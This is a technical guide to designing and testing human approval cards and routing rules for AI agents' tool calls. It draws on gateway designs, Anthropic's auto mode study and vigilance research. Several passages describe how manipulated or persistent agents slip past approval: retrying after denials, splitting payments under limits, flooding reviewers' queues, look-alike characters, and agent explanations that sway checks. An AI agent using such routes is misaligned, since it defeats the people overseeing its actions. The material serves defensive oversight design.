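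Kodathala and colleagues also read the code of OpenClaw's approval card and found that it escapes invisible characters, caps the length and redacts secrets. Of the ten agent runtimes they audited, only OpenClaw came with such a card. MCP's Python SDK passed on, unchanged, a message made up mostly of blank characters. It also passed on text that imitated trusted labels while the tool paid a different account. MCP's specification tells developers to use another mode for sensitive requests, but those who use the ordinary form have to add the escaping themselves.

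### What the reviewer can decide

"Approve once" should cover only the exact request on the card. The word "once" matters if the gateway also offers approvals that cover later requests.

"Deny" shouldn't require a reason, because that would make approval easier than refusal for a reviewer in a hurry. The agent still has to be told about the denial. OpenClaw posts it into the main agent's session so the agent doesn't keep waiting for a result. SafeHell returns a separate exit code for a refusal, so a program can distinguish a denied command from a broken connection.

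"Deny with a reason" sends the agent a short explanation, such as "wrong server, use staging", so it can submit a better request instead of guessing. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review page where the reviewer can also edit the agent's draft, and the agent can keep the corrections in its memory for future sessions. If a gateway allows editing, it should treat the edited version as a new request with its own digest and card. Reviewers shouldn't put anything confidential in a reason, since a manipulated agent might pass it on.

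The "Ask for more detail" button should first make the gateway run more lookups, such as the size of a table or the last change to a file. If the question is for the agent, the card should show the answer with the agent's explanation, and the request on the card must not change. TAP's default timeout of an hour leaves time for this, but Deno's 90 seconds doesn't, so in Deno the button should deny the request and send the question with the denial.

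If nobody answers, the gateway should treat the request as denied but tell the agent that it expired, since nobody has judged it. suiflex's example configuration gives the reviewer 120 seconds, and the log records expired requests separately from denied ones. OpenClaw also denies by default when it can't reach any approval screen. An operator can change that setting to allow everything, but then requests would be approved whenever a network fault made the screens unreachable. The buttons on a chat message must stop working after the deadline.

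An agent can also respond to a denial by asking again. ASU merges identical retries, shows one pending card per session, and locks the agent out after three denials. In the simulation, these and other limits lowered a persistent agent's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%. That is still high, so limiting repeated requests can't make up for a card that people approve by mistake.

### Focus, placement and typed confirmation

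Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways to make people look at the important line of a security dialog. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to review online games. The last game appeared to need a plugin, and a dialog asked for permission to install it. For some participants, the publisher shown was "Miicr0s0ft" instead of "Microsoft".

In several versions of the dialog, people had to complete a step before they could install the plugin, such as retyping the publisher's name, swiping the mouse across it or waiting for an animation. They could still close the dialog or choose the safer option immediately. The best designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

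The researchers then repeated one dialog many times before putting important information in a line that had been irrelevant. People who saw the delaying designs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, measured the effect of repetition itself. When an ordinary dialog was repeated more, the share of people who responded to a change fell to about a third. There was no such drop with two designs that made people interact with the changed text.

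The 2014 result is a good reason to use typed confirmation for acts that nobody can undo, because approval cards have the same problem of repetition. However, the participants were installing software rather than reviewing an agent's requests, and they weren't engineers responsible for a live system. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to annoy people and suggested it for cases where a mistake would be especially serious.

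The reviewer should type something specific to the request, such as `checkout-v2`, because typing "yes" or "DELETE" soon becomes a habit. At PocketOS, the useful words would have been "production database" rather than the volume's identifier. The gateway should disable pasting, as the researchers did. Typing also gives some protection against look-alike letters, because the name the reviewer types won't match one that contains different characters. But typing can't make anyone judge the request, and a reviewer can copy a name correctly without knowing that the live shop depends on it.

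These experiments don't settle where the buttons should go, so the following recommendations are based on common sense. No key should trigger approval when the card opens, because the reviewer may be pressing Enter in another window. If the system needs a default button, it should be "Deny". The two buttons should be far enough apart that a thumb can't hit the wrong one, and in the same positions on every card. On a phone, "Deny" can stay visible at the bottom of the screen, while "Approve once" comes at the end of the card, so the reviewer has to scroll through the rest to reach it.

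The gateway must also never replace a card while someone is looking at it, or a tap meant for one request could approve another. ASU's page leaves a card unchanged while it is on screen, and new requests should queue behind it.

### Grants for later requests

A grant saves the reviewer from answering the same question repeatedly, but it also approves requests that nobody has seen. The existing designs differ in how much those later requests may change:

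| Grant | Later requests it covers | What may change | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Same credential, method and route | The body | After 15 minutes to 4 hours on the dashboard, or 30 minutes from a chat button |
| SafeHell | The byte-identical command | Nothing in the command's text | After 300 seconds in the example configuration |
| ASU | Same tool and session, with matching arguments | An amount up to a cap, and free text up to a set length | At a set time or after a set number of uses |
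| OpenClaw's "allow always" | Same arguments and working directory | Nothing in the arguments | When someone removes it |

TAP derives the grant from the request the reviewer has just read, so nobody can type in a wider grant by mistake. The checkbox on its approval page is labelled "Also allow identical requests for 30 min", but "identical" means only that the credential, method and route are the same. If a reviewer ticks this box when approving one Slack message, the agent can post any text to any channel for 30 minutes, because the channel and the text are both in the request body.

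The gap is worse with GraphQL, where requests with very different effects can share a method and address. A reviewer might approve a harmless query that lists Railway's volumes and tick the box for a 30-minute same-route grant. That grant would also cover the request that deleted PocketOS's database. TAP lets operators name addresses that always need approval, even during a grant, but that rule would apply to every request to the address, harmless or not. A same-route grant is reasonable only where the route and method determine what the request does, or where the operator would accept any body the agent could send.

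SafeHell's grant is much narrower. It suits an agent that checks the same service every minute, and it can't cover a different server path or an extra option. Some risk remains because a script the command runs can change within those five minutes. The approval window should also state how long the approval lasts, because a reviewer who types `y` may think it covers only one run.

ASU's design is the best model for HTTP because it compares the contents of the request. Recipients, accounts, paths and URLs can never change under a grant. However, a grant makes a careless approval more harmful. In the simulation, a reviewer who approved 30% of cards without reading them let one attack through 30% of the time without grants and 70% with them, because one careless approval also covered the later requests. Grants reduced the rate from 20% to zero for the more attentive simulated reviewer.

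The card should therefore show the grant as a separate choice, with everything it covers:

```
ALSO ALLOW LATER REQUESTS?
Until     14:39 today, at most 5 times
Agent     prod-codex, this session only
Using     slack-bot
Request   POST https://slack.com
          /api/chat.postMessage
channel   "C123456" only
text      ANY TEXT, up to 500 characters
          Nobody will review it

[Approve once]
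[Approve and allow later requests]
```

The capital letters mark what the agent may change. The gateway should build this text from the rule it will enforce, and bind the approval to both that rule and the first request. To match later requests, it has to parse their addresses, because two different URL strings can lead to the same place. *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026) notes that it is tempting to treat a URL as a plain string.

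Grants shouldn't be available for actions that nobody can undo, or through an interface with weaker checks than the original approval. If a TAP credential requires a passkey, a chat button can't open a grant for it, and the reviewer has to use the passkey. TAP also caps every grant at 24 hours, logs each use with the grant's identifier, and lets the operator revoke a grant early.

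## Choosing which calls get a card and testing whether reviewers catch dangerous ones

A reviewer who has just approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, however good the card is. Anthropic tested this approval fatigue before it made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, an AI model checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one.

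Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

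Human review would have added little as a second check after auto mode. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How much weight Anthropic's figures can bear

Anthropic was assessing its own feature, and the result supported a decision to turn that feature on for most customers. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. They saw prompts from a coding tool rather than cards with an effect line, a target and a credential, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for a well-designed card. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

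Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. The 97% is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because if 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is unsafe. The settings files are better evidence of fatigue. Among active command-line users, 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that allow nearly as much.

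Knowing about the risk doesn't seem to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

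In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. For example, an automated check may find nothing to flag in an instruction to install an ordinary-looking package. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

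Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Approval cards are meant for the calls that make such changes. People can follow this advice only if they see few enough cards to read each one, so the operator has to choose which requests get a card.

### Four routes for a request

A gateway can allow a request, refuse it, pass it to an automated check, or show a card to a person. The choice depends on whether the operator can undo the effect, what the target is, what the credential permits, and whether data leaves the organisation.

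| Route | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The request changes nothing important and exposes nothing sensitive | Read the status of a web service |
| Refuse | Nobody at the company should approve it, or the gateway can't read it | Delete the backups of the production database |
| Automated check | The operator can undo it, and there are too many variations for fixed rules | Change a setting in staging |
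| Human card | It is hard to undo, affects production or sends data outside, and may still be legitimate | Email 3,000 customers |

One bad answer rules out "allow". Reading a table changes no data, but the request needs a card if the table holds customer records and the agent will send them to an outside company. Deleting a test file is harmless, but "allow" is ruled out if the credential also works in production and the gateway can't tell which environment the path belongs to.

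An automated check is better at recognising danger than at judging whether the user wanted the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier version of one such check. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second stage that reasoned about the flagged ones cut this to 0.4% across 10,000 real tool calls. The complete check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

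In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite a branch's history. A person who knows what the team intended can better judge what the user approved, which is a good reason to send such cases to a card. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own prose from the check to prevent the agent from swaying the decision. A gateway should do the same with the agent's explanation.

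Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person in Slack. The engineer who built it dropped the project when auto mode came out, so there are no results on how well people reviewed the other 10%.

Fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* followed 113 people without a software background through a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model handled the routine actions, reducing the prompts from 18 to 10, people blocked 53.9%. However, 18 prompts are too few to show the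 fatigue of a working week.

Participants in a third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who reviewed every action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when asked. An operator writing gateway rules can similarly rely too much on cards, because showing one feels cautious. Refusing is safer for a request that nobody should approve.

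The opposite mistake is to turn every frequently approved request into an allow rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of a real preference. Before writing an allow rule, the operator should be able to explain why every request that fits it is harmless, without relying on the number of past approvals.

### Where simple rules misfire

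TAP checks each HTTP request against a credential's rules in this order:

1. If the address is on the list that always needs approval, ask a person.
2. If the address is on the automatic list, approve the request, whatever its method.
3. If the method is on the automatic list, approve the request.
4. If the method is on the list that needs approval, ask a person.
5. Otherwise, ask a person.

Two features of this order are worth copying. The strictest exceptions come first, so a broad rule can't override them, and a request that matches nothing gets a card. But an operator who thinks only about addresses can let a destructive request through. Suppose acme puts `api.github.com/repos/acme/checkout-v2` on the automatic list so that an agent can read the repository's details. A DELETE request to the same address would remove the repository, and it would pass at step 2 even if the operator has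 listed DELETE as a method that needs approval, because TAP doesn't check that list until step 4.

Rules based only on the HTTP method also misclassify calls, since a GET can download every customer record and a POST may be a harmless search. Each unnecessary card makes reviewers a little less likely to read the next one.

A rule should therefore combine the method, host, path and credential, and the body where it matters. For GitHub, acme's rules might look like this, with the gateway using the first one that fits:

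```
1  REFUSE  DELETE /repos/acme/{repo}
           if the repo is in the list of live services
2  CARD    DELETE /repos/acme/{repo}
3  ALLOW   GET    /repos/acme/{repo}
           with the credential "github-read"
4  CHECK   PATCH  /repos/acme/{repo}
           if the body changes only "description"
5  CARD    anything else on api.github.com
```

The first rule blocks a request to delete `checkout-v2`, which runs the live shop, so no one has to review it. A request to delete `checkout-v1` gets a card because only a colleague can say whether the team still needs it. A PATCH that makes a repository public falls through to the last rule because it changes more than the description.

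SafeHell does something similar for SSH commands. suiflex's example configuration allows `systemctl status *` and `docker logs *` on a staging server and denies `rm *`, `mkfs*` and `* > *`. A command on neither list waits for someone to type `y`. SafeHell checks the deny list before asking for approval, so nobody can approve a denied command by mistake. It also rejects an allow list that consists only of `*`.

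These patterns compare text, and `*` stands for any characters. The pattern `* > *` is meant to stop commands that overwrite a file, but it would also refuse this harmless count of large orders, because the database query contains a "greater than" sign:

```
psql shop -c 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE total > 100'
```

A mistake in an allow rule is worse than a mistake in a deny rule. A gateway should apply an allow rule only after it has parsed the command string and found a single command whose program and options all match the rule. A deny list can't cover every way to delete a file, so it can only supplement the default of asking a person.

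Rules based on an amount have to count totals. For example, if single payments under $50 pass without a card, ten payments of $49 should still require one. In the simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that split a large payment into small ones always succeeded when the gateway checked each payment separately, and never when it added them up. By default, their gateway, ASU, requires a new approval once a user's requests reach five changes or $200 within ten minutes, and no grant can bypass this card.

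### Limits on pending and repeated requests

A confused or manipulated agent can fill a reviewer's queue with approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven agent runtimes for a limit on waiting requests, and none had one. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 requests at once.

ASU allows one waiting card per session, three per reviewer across all sessions, and six calls per minute. SafeHell refuses an identical command repeated within 10 seconds and, in the example configuration, runs at most 60 commands an hour. TAP's hourly limit applies to each agent and resets on the hour, so an agent with a limit of 60 could send 60 requests at 10:59 and another 60 at 11:00. Checking each new request against the number sent in the previous 60 minutes avoids that burst.

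The gateway should set a separate limit on how many denials an agent can receive. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to reach their goal after a denial, so the gateway should count denials across the whole session, not only for identical requests. Auto mode stops and hands over to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total. A gateway should pause the agent at the same point and alert its operator, since another card would give a tired reviewer another chance to approve.

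With ASU's limits enabled, a persistent agent still succeeded about half the time in the October 2026 simulation, but that figure depends on how often the researchers assumed a reviewer would overlook a difference.

They also simulated fatigue by assuming that each prompt in a session of ten tasks made the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that went through without a card. The ranking of the three policies depends on how much fatigue is assumed, so operators can't use the simulation to determine how many cards are too many. It does show how a gateway with fewer cards can fail even when the reviewer is alert, because the dangerous request never reaches them.

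### Building matched test requests

To test whether a card works, an operator needs dangerous requests whose correct decision is already known. The best ones come in pairs that differ in one material field, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by noticing that field.

| Field that differs | Harmless request | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Send the March report to the finance team | The same email, with a blind copy to an unknown outside address |
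| Credential | Empty the table `sessions` with the test account | The same request with the production account |
| Path | Delete `/srv/app/releases/41`, an old version | Delete `/srv/app/releases/57`, the version now running |
| Value | Set log retention to 90 days | Set log retention to 0 days |

Real past requests are the best starting point for test cards because their names, lengths and wording already look right. The operator copies a request, changes one field, and asks a colleague who knows the system to confirm that only one of the two versions is safe to approve. Each reviewer should see only one version, chosen at random, because seeing both would make the dangerous one easier to identify.

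Before showing the cards to anyone, the operator should compare the two cards in each pair as they will appear. If they are identical, the card design has failed. In the tests with model reviewers, the agent described one attack and one harmless request in the same words, so no reviewer could have told them apart.

Test content has to look finished too, or people may deny harmless requests because of placeholder text, as the model reviewers did.

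### Running the tests in normal work

A special test session is quick to organise, but people in it expect dangerous requests. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. If half the cards in a session are dangerous, as in the November 2026 user study, the catch rate will probably be higher than in daily work, where dangerous requests are rare.

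Airports deal with the same problem by testing security screeners on the job. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports, under EU rules, retrain screeners who miss too many of these images. Professional screeners rated 34% of a sample of test images as unrealistic in some way. The share was 8% for images projected onto a bag and 65% for those on loose items in a tray. If reviewers learn to recognise the test cards, the catch rate will measure that skill instead of their ability to spot dangerous calls.

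A gateway can insert test cards as follows:

1. Tell the reviewers that tests will happen, but not when.
2. Create the test request inside the gateway, not through an agent. Mark its stored record as a test, attach no credential, and make the code that sends requests refuse every marked record.
3. Place the card in the normal queue, between real ones. Never put it in place of a real request or make an urgent one wait behind it.
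4. Record the decision, the time it took, what the reviewer opened, and how many cards they had already seen that day. Count an expired card separately from a denial.
5. After a denial, ask which field was the reason.
6. Show at once that the card was a test and point to the field that mattered.

Someone on duty also needs a list of the current tests, because a good reviewer who sees a test request to send customer data to a stranger may start revoking credentials. A colleague must be able to stop that within a minute.

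The field in step 5 matters because people can deny a dangerous request for the wrong reason. If a reviewer refuses the email with the hidden recipient because they dislike its subject line, the catch rate goes up even though the card failed to alert them to the recipient.

Inserting test cases can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones and mixed in extra trials that contained a target. In one experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For a letter that appeared in few of them, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% was too small to distinguish from chance. They recommend immediate feedback, since people who got it did better overall.

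Finding a letter on a screen is much simpler than judging a database command, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. Still, an operator who tests only for extra recipients may end up with reviewers who check the recipients and skip the credential, so the tests should rotate through all the material fields. The tests themselves may also keep reviewers alert, so the catch rate could fall if the operator stops testing.

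More frequent targets can also make people too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. The harmless half of each pair measures false alarms.

### The arithmetic of a test

The catch rate is the number of dangerous test requests denied, divided by the number shown. If reviewers deny 48 of 60, it is 80%. Sixty cards are a small sample, so the operator also needs a range of plausible values. Wilson's formula for a 95% interval works well at this size:

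```
( p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) )  /  ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cards, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The operator can be fairly sure that reviewers miss more than 10% of dangerous requests, but can't tell whether the miss rate is closer to 12% or 32%.

Reviewers who catch all 60 dangerous cards in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in 20. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 60 cards is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which is 5% when m is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of cards gives a quick estimate of this 95% upper limit on the miss rate. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the operator would need about 300 dangerous cards with no misses.

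Wilson's formula also treats decisions as independent, which they aren't when a few people make them all. Suppose six reviewers each saw ten of the 60 cards, and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.1. The 60 decisions then provide about as much information as 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 32, independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 63% to 90%. Spreading the 60 cards across ten reviewers, with six each, would give a narrower interval.

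Comparing two designs takes more cards. The operator needs about 200 dangerous cards per design for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 80% to 90%. If one card in 100 is a dangerous test, collecting just 60 results takes 6,000 cards, which a small team may not see in a year. Such a team can compare designs in separate sessions with a higher share of dangerous cards, then use the tests inserted into daily work to measure how much lower the catch rate is there.

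The false-denial rate deserves the same attention, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The table below shows the average result for 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, under four combinations of rates.

| Catch rate | False-denial rate | Dangerous requests that run | Harmless requests denied | Share of denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 3% (assumed) | 4.3 | 30 | 2% |
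| 75.8% (best interface in the user study) | 14.2% | 1.2 | 141 | 3% |
| 80% (the example above) | 5% (assumed) | 1.0 | 50 | 7% |
| 83% (the earlier auto mode) | 0.4% | 0.9 | 4 | 51% |

The second and third rows have similar catch rates, but the second has 91 more wrongly denied requests. After a few weeks, someone will probably ask to turn off the approval step. The last row combines results from two separate sets of actions, and real traffic may contain harder cases. It still shows why an automated check suits large numbers of routine requests, and why people should see a smaller group in which dangerous requests are more common. If routing cuts the 1,000 requests to 50 cards and all 5 dangerous ones are among them, a false-denial rate of 5% means about two wrong denials instead of 50.

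Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time.

### Finding the cause of a miss

When a reviewer approves a dangerous test request, the operator should first check whether the card contained the fact that made the request dangerous. If the cards for the two requests in the pair look the same, or differ only in an identifier nobody could recognise, training the reviewer won't help, and the gateway needs another field or lookup.

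If the fact was on the card, the operator can show the same card to a few colleagues who haven't seen it, with no time limit, and ask what the request would do and whether anything looks wrong. If they can't find the problem either, the display is at fault. The fact may be below the first screen, behind a button or in words that only their author understands. The gateway's record of what the reviewer opened can show whether they missed it for this reason, since someone who never opened the full recipient list couldn't have seen the last name on it.

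If the colleagues spot the problem quickly, the reviewer probably missed it through inattention. A very short decision time or a long run of earlier cards supports this explanation. Becker et al. used eye tracking to identify misses where people never looked at the target. A gateway can only record whether a field was on the screen and for how long, which is weaker evidence because people can stare at a line without reading it.

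Suppose five of the 12 misses in the example come from the pair in which only the credential differs, and both cards show just "database login". Four come from the email pair, where the outside address is in a collapsed list. The other three involve different fields, and all came after the reviewer's fortieth card of the day, with decisions in under four seconds. The operator should add the credential identity to the card, move the outside address to the top, and send fewer requests to that reviewer. If the first two changes prevented all nine misses from those two pairs, the catch rate would be 57 of 60, or 95%. The operator has to confirm that with new pairs, because the reviewers now know the old ones.

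For the most serious requests, a second reviewer may help more than further tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make cancer screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Becker and colleagues note that experiments on second readers have had conflicting results and that a second reader can be too expensive. TAP lets an operator require more than one approval for a credential, which is practical if it applies to only a few requests a week. The two reviewers should decide without seeing each other's answer, or the second may trust the first.
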